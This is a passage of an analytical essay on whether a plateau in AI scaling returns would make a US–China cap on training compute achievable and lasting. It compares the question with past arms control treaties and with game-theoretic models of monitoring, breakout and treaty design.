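Iraq shows how serious the problem can be. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that guarded him, which was also responsible for concealing weapons. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so he couldn't safely allow that access. Iraq no longer had the weapons, but because Saddam obstructed inspections of those sites, American officials concluded that he was hiding them,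 and the United States invaded in 2003.

### Biological weapons

The American decision on biological weapons fits the thesis best. In November 1969, President Nixon renounced their use, gave up the stockpile and restricted research to defence. Officials reviewing the policy saw little military need for germ weapons, which act slowly, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack.

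But field trials in the Pacific during the 1960s had suggested that germ weapons could affect huge areas, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of making them. This power was also partly a reason to give them up. Germ weapons were cheaper than nuclear ones and could let much poorer countries threaten the United States, so it gained from discouraging other countries from acquiring them. Nixon also faced criticism over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and over the deaths of thousands of sheep near a nerve-gas testing site in Utah.

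The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Scharre and Lamberth think it benefited from prohibitions on poison that go back to ancient times. The convention had no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded a secret weapons programme, much of it inside an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

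Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, explain why such a programme is hard to detect. Inspectors need to see more when a technology's military uses are hard to tell from its civilian ones, and they might learn more unrelated secrets when armies and the economy use it widely. Both are true of modern biotechnology, which they place in a "dead zone" with cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles and recent space technology. The 1972 convention is the only agreement Vaynman and Volpe find there, and they consider it flawed.

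Nixon's officials judged in 1969 that the United States didn't need germ weapons, and they could have been right even if Moscow wanted them. But the Soviet programme shows that rivals can value the same weapon differently. A plateau might likewise convince Washington but not Beijing that larger training runs are pointless, especially if each government kept its best results secret.

### The test ban of 1963

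In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They allowed underground testing because they wanted to keep developing nuclear weapons.

Atmospheric testing had become easier to give up. The United States had been testing underground since 1957, and both superpowers had just carried out large series of atmospheric tests. Some American officers still wanted to test very large bombs and study the effects of nuclear explosions on missile defences. President Kennedy promised a vigorous underground testing programme to win the support of the Joint Chiefs.

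Other pressures for the treaty had little to do with military value. Radioactive fallout in milk and children's teeth alarmed parents. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments, and Kennedy hoped to slow China's progress towards a bomb. China refused to sign the treaty and tested a bomb in 1964.

The dispute over inspections explains much of which tests the treaty banned. A country could detect atmospheric tests from abroad, but a small underground test could be mistaken for an earthquake. For a complete ban, the Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three. So the three governments banned the tests they could detect without inspections. The test ban isn't one of Coe and Vaynman's cases, but it fits their theory well.

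Testing then moved underground, and about two thirds of all American nuclear tests took place after the treaty. The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did much less to slow weapons development.

The treaty also banned peaceful nuclear explosions in the same places, because they would have looked much like weapons tests. It forbade any explosion that spread radioactive debris across a border, which made it harder for American engineers to dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosives, as they had hoped to do under Project Plowshare. The three governments accepted this civilian loss to make the military limit workable, and the loss was small because the harbours and canals were only plans.

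### Missile defence in 1972

Maurer (2018) shows in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that some of the American officials who shaped the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 thought missile defences could stop a large attack, although many scientists doubted it. The treaty is therefore not a clear case of two rivals giving up something that didn't work.

Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defense than the Soviets could build. In March 1969, Laird proposed Safeguard, a missile defense system with a dozen sites. Its opponents at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency thought missile defense was dangerous because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first, and its rival might then attack early out of fear.

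In August 1969 the first phase of Safeguard survived in the Senate when Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tied vote. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress wouldn't pay for 12 sites any time soon, so they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviets to the number of sites Congress would pay for. In April 1970 the United States proposed a limit of one or two sites each, and the Soviets accepted the idea.

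Laird and Packard regretted the offer as soon as Congress seemed willing to fund more. In 1971 their department asked for four American sites to one Soviet site, and American negotiators later lowered this to two for one. The department then proposed putting thousands of short-range interceptors next to American missile silos, with the Soviets still limited to Moscow. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, decided that the Soviets would accept only equal numbers. The treaty allowed two sites each, and the two governments later reduced this to one.

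The Defense Department got some of what it wanted in the details. The United States could keep testing at permitted ranges, research more exotic defences as long as it didn't test them, and withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Maurer argues that the compromise worked because the two American camps had different time horizons. One wanted to permanently ban a dangerous technology, and the other wanted to hold the Soviets back until American technology and politics had improved.

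The United States shut down its only Safeguard site in 1976, soon after completing it. In 1972, however, Laird and Packard evidently believed that the United States was giving up something of value in the treaty. Although the system Congress would pay for had lost value, their estimate of what the technology could become had not fallen.

Work on offensive missiles and research on defences continued after the treaty. Trachtenberg points out that the greatest build-up of large Soviet missiles able to attack American forces came after it was signed, although its supporters had expected the opposite. The timing alone doesn't show that the treaty caused the build-up. Without the treaty, the Soviets might have built even more missiles to overwhelm a large American defence.

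By the late 1990s, many of the people who had seen the treaty as temporary thought the technology was ready. They also worried about states with small missile arsenals, such as North Korea. After Russia refused to amend the treaty, President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave, and the withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The treaty's end after 30 years could be called a failure, but Maurer observes that it was also what some of the treaty's first supporters had intended.

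### Battleships and cruisers

In 1922 the main naval powers limited their battleships, while most admirals still regarded these ships as the core of a fleet. American aircraft had sunk a former German battleship in a trial the year before, but the ship was anchored and undefended.

The Washington Naval Treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships and similar large warships each. Japan could have 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. No new ship of this kind could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.

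Scharre and Lamberth say the governments agreed mainly to avoid an expensive race. The military value of a battleship depended on how many the other side had. If Britain and the United States had each built ten more, both would have been poorer and neither would have been stronger against the other. A weapon can therefore be very valuable to each rival but worth almost nothing to the two together. The same was true of the training runs in the earlier example, which left both companies $5 billion worse off.

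Japan accepted a smaller fleet under the ratios, and in return the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which left Japan stronger near home. No country had to admit inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear about any new ones.

Spending on large warships fell for more than a decade, but competition shifted to cruisers. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns but didn't limit their number, so navies built many of them up to the permitted size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on overall cruiser limits. The major powers, except France and Italy, agreed on them in London in 1930. The Washington treaty also let navies convert some unfinished warships into aircraft carriers, and the United States converted two, the *Lexington* and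 the *Saratoga*.

Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the interwar naval treaties, and their limits expired at the end of 1936. Coe and Vaynman attribute this ending to political changes in Japan and Germany. Gray's paradox describes the ending fairly well, but it doesn't explain why rivals had accepted real limits on their most prized ships.

### Giving up missiles that worked

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the clearest counterexample to the thesis. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, nearly 2,700 missiles. Many had entered service only a few years earlier. Vaynman and Volpe note that such missiles could serve more purposes than intercontinental ones, at lower cost.

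The American and Soviet governments each gave up useful missiles to remove the other side's missiles, which it feared. American Pershing II missiles in West Germany could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and Soviet SS-20s threatened America's allies in Europe. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev both also hoped to eliminate nuclear weapons eventually. Some observers think Gorbachev made large concessions because he was politically weak.

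Disagreement over inspection had blocked an agreement in the early 1980s. The missiles moved on mobile launchers, so satellites couldn't reliably count them. The Americans demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. In the second round of talks, they proposed inspections at a single production plant, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals were objecting more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect Soviet power.

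According to Coe and Vaynman, the change between the two rounds was in how dangerous inspection seemed. The missiles still had some use. The treaty left similar missiles on ships and aircraft legal, so each side kept other ways to attack some of the same targets. The United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of violating the treaty.

### The agreements nobody signed

Many arms control treaties covered weapons of limited value, but this does not by itself show that low value leads to agreement. People study treaties more than failed talks, because treaties leave texts, memoirs and anniversaries. States may also have failed to agree on other weapons of equally low value, or dropped them without a treaty. Germany, for example, withdrew a saw-backed bayonet during the First World War after reports that enemy troops were torturing and killing soldiers found with it.

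Coe and Vaynman avoid part of this problem by studying failures too. The interwar powers discussed limits on armies and air forces but never agreed on any. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so the limits needed inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because inspectors would have seen how poorly prepared it was. The French might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend France.

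Talks about long-range missiles failed in the 1960s and succeeded in 1972, although the missiles hadn't lost their value in the meantime. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success to better spy satellites, which let governments see more. Vaynman and Volpe think missiles had also become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because armies had moved them from open launch pads to underground silos.

Talks on anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, failed three times between 1978 and 1989, although both superpowers recognised the danger of an arms race in space. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans refused.

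Vaynman and Volpe cover 24 military technologies, including many that no agreement limited. They leave out components such as microprocessors, which are neither weapons nor vehicles for weapons. Including these components would have made their theory look stronger, because no treaty limits them. But Vaynman and Volpe point out that states had little reason to want such a treaty, so its absence is weak evidence about whether states could have agreed to limit chips.

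### What carries over to training compute

The naval treaty is the best support for the plateau argument, although battleships had not lost their value. Two governments can both gain from capping training runs that mainly cancel each other out, as they could with battleships. But if a plateau also removes each side's fear of falling behind, the governments have little left to negotiate.

A cap on training would probably shift competition elsewhere, possibly to longer reasoning and better methods, as earlier arms treaties shifted it to cruisers and underground tests. Developers would also have a reason to train right up to the permitted number of operations, much as navies built cruisers almost exactly at the 10,000-ton limit.

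A cap in FLOP would at least be clear. Scharre and Lamberth warn that "no AI" lacks the clarity of "no gas" because people disagree about what counts as AI, but a cap on operations is more like a cap on tonnage. However, precise technical rules can leave gaps when a technology is new. In 1899 governments banned projectiles filled with poison gas but not gas released from canisters, which Germany then used in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore expect early limits to last longer if they target what a weapon is for. That is difficult with a training run, since nobody can be sure beforehand what the model will be able to do.

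The comparison with AI is weakest on civilian use. Battleships and missile defences had no civilian market, but a large training run may produce a model that writes software for a bank, helps a chemist and plans a military operation. A compute cap would therefore hurt companies and their customers as well as defence ministries, and the model's low military value wouldn't reduce the civilian losses.

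Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control military AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Inspectors couldn't tell military systems from civilian ones without studying their inner workings, which would expose secrets about everything else the systems do. They suggest rules on how states behave rather than what they possess, but admit that other states could respond to a violation only after the damage was done. Such rules would do little to reassure people who support a cap because they fear a catastrophe.

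Their pessimism applies mainly to rules that forbid military AI but allow civilian AI. A training cap covers both, so inspectors wouldn't need to know what a model was for. They would still have to distinguish training from other computing, and a visit to a data centre could expose the secrets of everyone who used it.

Coe and Vaynman discuss a similar trade in a footnote. The interwar powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. Violations would have been easier to spot, and inspections might have been unnecessary. But the ban would have sacrificed the economic benefits of cars and lorries, and if those were worth too much, no such deal was possible. Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out deals of this kind, which they say need further research.

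A plateau in training would reduce this sacrifice. If the largest training runs hardly improved civilian products, governments would lose little by banning them for everyone, just as they lost little by banning peaceful nuclear explosions in the atmosphere. A limit on all AI hardware would be more like the ban on motor vehicles, because people would still want the chips to run the models they already had.

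## Whether an agreement made during a plateau would last

During a scaling plateau, a government gives up little by signing a cap on training compute. But if someone then finds a method that makes large training runs worthwhile again, a government could gain a great deal by breaking the cap and could fall behind by keeping to it. Governments that signed because the cap required little of them would then need another reason to comply.

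The risk is greatest when only one side knows about the new method. If both know, they can renegotiate or leave the agreement together. But a government whose laboratory made the discovery could keep it secret and start a prohibited training run while its rival still believes in the plateau and does little to check for violations.

### How a pause runs out of time

*Agreements Have a Clock*, which Li Gan published in November 2026, works out how long two rival countries could sustain a mutual pause. One country leads and the other follows. The follower improves through its own research and by copying the leader, which closes a fixed share of the gap between them each month. Copying slows down as the gap narrows, because there is less left to copy. If the leader halts and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

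T = ln(1 + δG / a) / δ

months. G is the gap in capability, δ is the share of it that copying closes each month, and a is the speed of the follower's own research. In Gan's main example, which lets research speed up, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Copying supplies 81% of its progress at the start.

Now suppose both countries pause their research but keep buying chips, so their compute doubles every six months. The gap between them stays the same, but a follower that secretly restarts its research later in the pause has more hardware and catches up sooner. It would need 8.61 months to catch up if it restarted after 12 months of the pause, and 5.74 months if it restarted after 24. The response window, which is the time the leader has to discover the violation and respond, is this catch-up time minus any delay in restarting the leader's own programme.

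Inspectors discover a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, so they find it within a window of w months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time. If inspectors do find out, its rival restarts and it gets 1.0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] = 0.383

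Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and neither will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. So m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. Monitoring at that level deters cheating only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, the monitoring needed to deter cheating would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

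| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and copies nothing | never starts |

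The model stops applying at 31.8, because after that date the example's 36-month pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up.

In this model, inspectors would catch only 32% of violations in time at the minimum level of monitoring needed to deter cheating. Monitoring also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because each country will still race if it expects the other to.

Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration. The model treats being overtaken as a serious loss even if it is temporary, although in the simulation behind the example, a leader that waited out the full pause would still reach the final level of capability first. The example uses the same 18-month scenario of very fast progress as Gan's pause model. Stretching the scenario to 36 months only moves the result from month 18.9 to month 19.1, but that check keeps the payoffs and the initial catch-up time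 the same, so it doesn't represent a plateau.

The test matters for proposals such as the AI Futures Project's Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause for five years from 2035.

### What flat returns would change

Gan doesn't analyse a plateau, so the figures here are inferred from the paper's formulas. In its example, survival is worth 1 and strategic control of AI is worth 4. The two countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The payoffs also include development costs and a chance of catastrophe, which is 10% if both countries pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both race. A plateau would presumably reduce the value of control and the chance of catastrophe. The table changes these two and leaves everything else, including hardware growth, unchanged. The rows with a 20% risk halve all three chances of catastrophe.

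| Value of control | Risk in a race | Response window needed | Cooperation can hold until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 6.9 months | month 18.9 |
| 3 | 40% | 4.6 months | about month 30 |
| 4 | 20% | 17.8 months | never starts |
| 3 | 20% | 13.7 months | never starts |
| 2 | 20% | 6.0 months | about month 23 |
| 1 | 20% | none | nobody gains by cheating |

A smaller prize makes an agreement last longer, as supporters of the plateau argument would hope. Less danger has the opposite effect, because countries gain less from cooperating and won't spend as much on monitoring. When Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe in the underlying scenario from 75% to 25%, cooperation at the original monitoring cost fails almost immediately, at month 0.1. A plateau therefore makes an agreement last longer only if it shrinks the prize enough to outweigh the effect of the reduced danger.

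A smaller prize can also remove the incentive to retaliate. With the original risks and a prize of 2.5, cheating yields 2.0 and complying yields about 1.8. But a country that discovers the cheating gets 0.60 by staying paused and 0.55 by joining a race, so it wouldn't retaliate. More inspectors wouldn't deter cheating, because detection wouldn't lead to retaliation.

Flat returns to compute would slow the follower's catch-up. In Gan's model, quadrupling a country's research compute doubles the speed of its research. If extra compute did nothing for research, the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months however many chips it bought. A plateau in training returns might have a smaller effect, since chips also speed up experiments with new methods.

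A plateau would probably also narrow the gap in AI capability between the two countries. In the paper, a follower that is still six months behind but has the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months to catch up, even without copying. Being overtaken by a slightly better model may not matter much while returns to scaling are flat, but it would if the next method turned that small lead into a large one.

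### When returns recover

Suppose two governments sign an agreement when control is worth 2, the risks are half of Gan's, and extra chips do nothing for research. The response window is 12 months, and inspectors have an 18% chance of catching a violation within it, which is enough to deter cheating. A year later, a new method restores all of Gan's original values. The chips that both countries have bought in the meantime now speed up research, which shortens the window to 8.61 months. Deterrence now requires a 32% chance of catching a violation in time, but the same inspectors have only a 13% chance, so cheating is worth 2.9 and complying 2.5.

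At that point the governments could still save the agreement with 2.7 times as much monitoring, which would cost less than each gains from cooperating. If the method appeared at month 24, the monitoring needed would cost more than they gained, and the agreement would fail even if both wanted to keep it. In both cases they would have to learn about the method and expand inspections before anyone used it, but a government that still believed in the plateau would see no reason to pay for more inspections.

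### Reviews and lower caps

Scheduled reviews give governments a chance to notice that the plateau has ended. MIRI's draft treaty has a review conference every three years, though Scher and colleagues say the conferences may need to be more frequent. In Gan's original example, the treaty's first conference would come 17 months after cooperation stopped being worthwhile. Frequent reviews take few resources, but each one gives a government that wants weaker terms another chance to demand them.

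Tests could give an earlier warning. Under the draft, the treaty's technical body can evaluate new models trained below the cap to learn how much capability a given number of operations now produces. An unexpected jump would suggest somebody had found a better training method. These tests would miss a method that works only in large runs, or one that a laboratory uses only at a secret site.

Lowering the cap deals with a different failure, in which a new method makes permitted training runs dangerous. The head of the technical body can change the threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council's first two members, the United States and China, each have a veto, so if either benefited from the new method, it could block approval and let the lower cap lapse.

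Negotiators could reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until both countries agreed to lift it. That would give one official a great deal of power, and a mistaken cut could delay harmless projects for years. A lower cap also would not stop a government that is secretly breaking the old one.

### Expiry and withdrawal

An expiry date reassures governments that they won't be stuck with a cap that has become burdensome. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, rates a fixed time limit highly for clarity and precedent but poorly for accuracy, because the date may arrive while the danger remains. Developers who expected the cap to lapse could spend the final months preparing larger training runs, and lobbyists would know when to apply pressure. Expiry also favours any government that wants to race, because it can end the cap by refusing to renew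 it.

Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. These would cover preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The cap would then rise because people were better prepared for powerful AI, which is a better reason than larger training runs becoming profitable again. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

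In Gan's model, a much shorter pause, of less than 12 months, would end before the follower could catch up, so the leader would keep its lead even if it detected nothing. The governments could then renew the pause if inspectors had confirmed that nobody had already started. But with hardware still growing, the second term could safely last only about 8.6 months, and later terms would have to be shorter still, so the governments would be renegotiating almost constantly.

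Withdrawal clauses also affect what happens when returns to scaling recover. Finke would let a country leave because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. That period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members could respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. It would also give a rival time to restart its own programme, which makes open withdrawal much less dangerous than cheating. But the agreement might then collapse when it was most needed.

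The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues makes leaving much harder. It requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing country must give up or disable its large chip clusters under supervision. Other members could still use sanctions, sabotage or even force against that country if it later tried to build superintelligence. These terms remove most of the reward for leaving, if anyone can enforce them against a superpower. They also make signing a much bigger commitment than it might seem from how little a country gives up by accepting a cap during a plateau.

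A government might claim that it no longer has to comply because the plateau has ended. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, allows a party to leave over a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties did not foresee the change, the original circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms their remaining obligations.

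If a treaty gave the plateau as its reason for the cap, a government could more easily claim that the cap no longer applied once returns recovered. Negotiators could block that claim by writing into the treaty that the cap would still apply. Each government would then have to consider what it might have to give up later, and some would probably decide not to sign.

### Limits on hardware growth

A cap on hardware growth would keep the response window from shrinking. If neither country could add research compute, the catch-up time in Gan's example would stay at 12 months, and there would be no stockpile of extra chips to run a new method on. But like any freeze on hardware, the cap would restrict AI services that people still wanted and preserve the leader's share of the world's chips.

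Scher and colleagues considered a stricter agreement that would dismantle existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that broke it might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose instead to leave the chips in place under inspection, mainly so that existing models could still be used, and acknowledged that this could leave little time to stop a country that decided to break the agreement.

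### Inspection before anyone needs it

Inspectors who are already at work when a new method appears can respond faster and probably at lower cost. Speed and cost both make a large difference in Gan's example, where halving the cost of monitoring adds almost 13 months and a two-month delay in restarting subtracts eight months. However, governments would have to pay these inspectors and expose some secrets to them during years when there might be nothing to find.

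Inspectors also need the authority to enter sites. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, with access to a site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence, whistleblowers and routine monitoring of declared sites.

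By November 2026 the two governments had built very little of this. In September they had discussed an emergency channel for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition" between the two countries, The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

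VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government had explained how it would work. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include foreign inspectors in American data centres.
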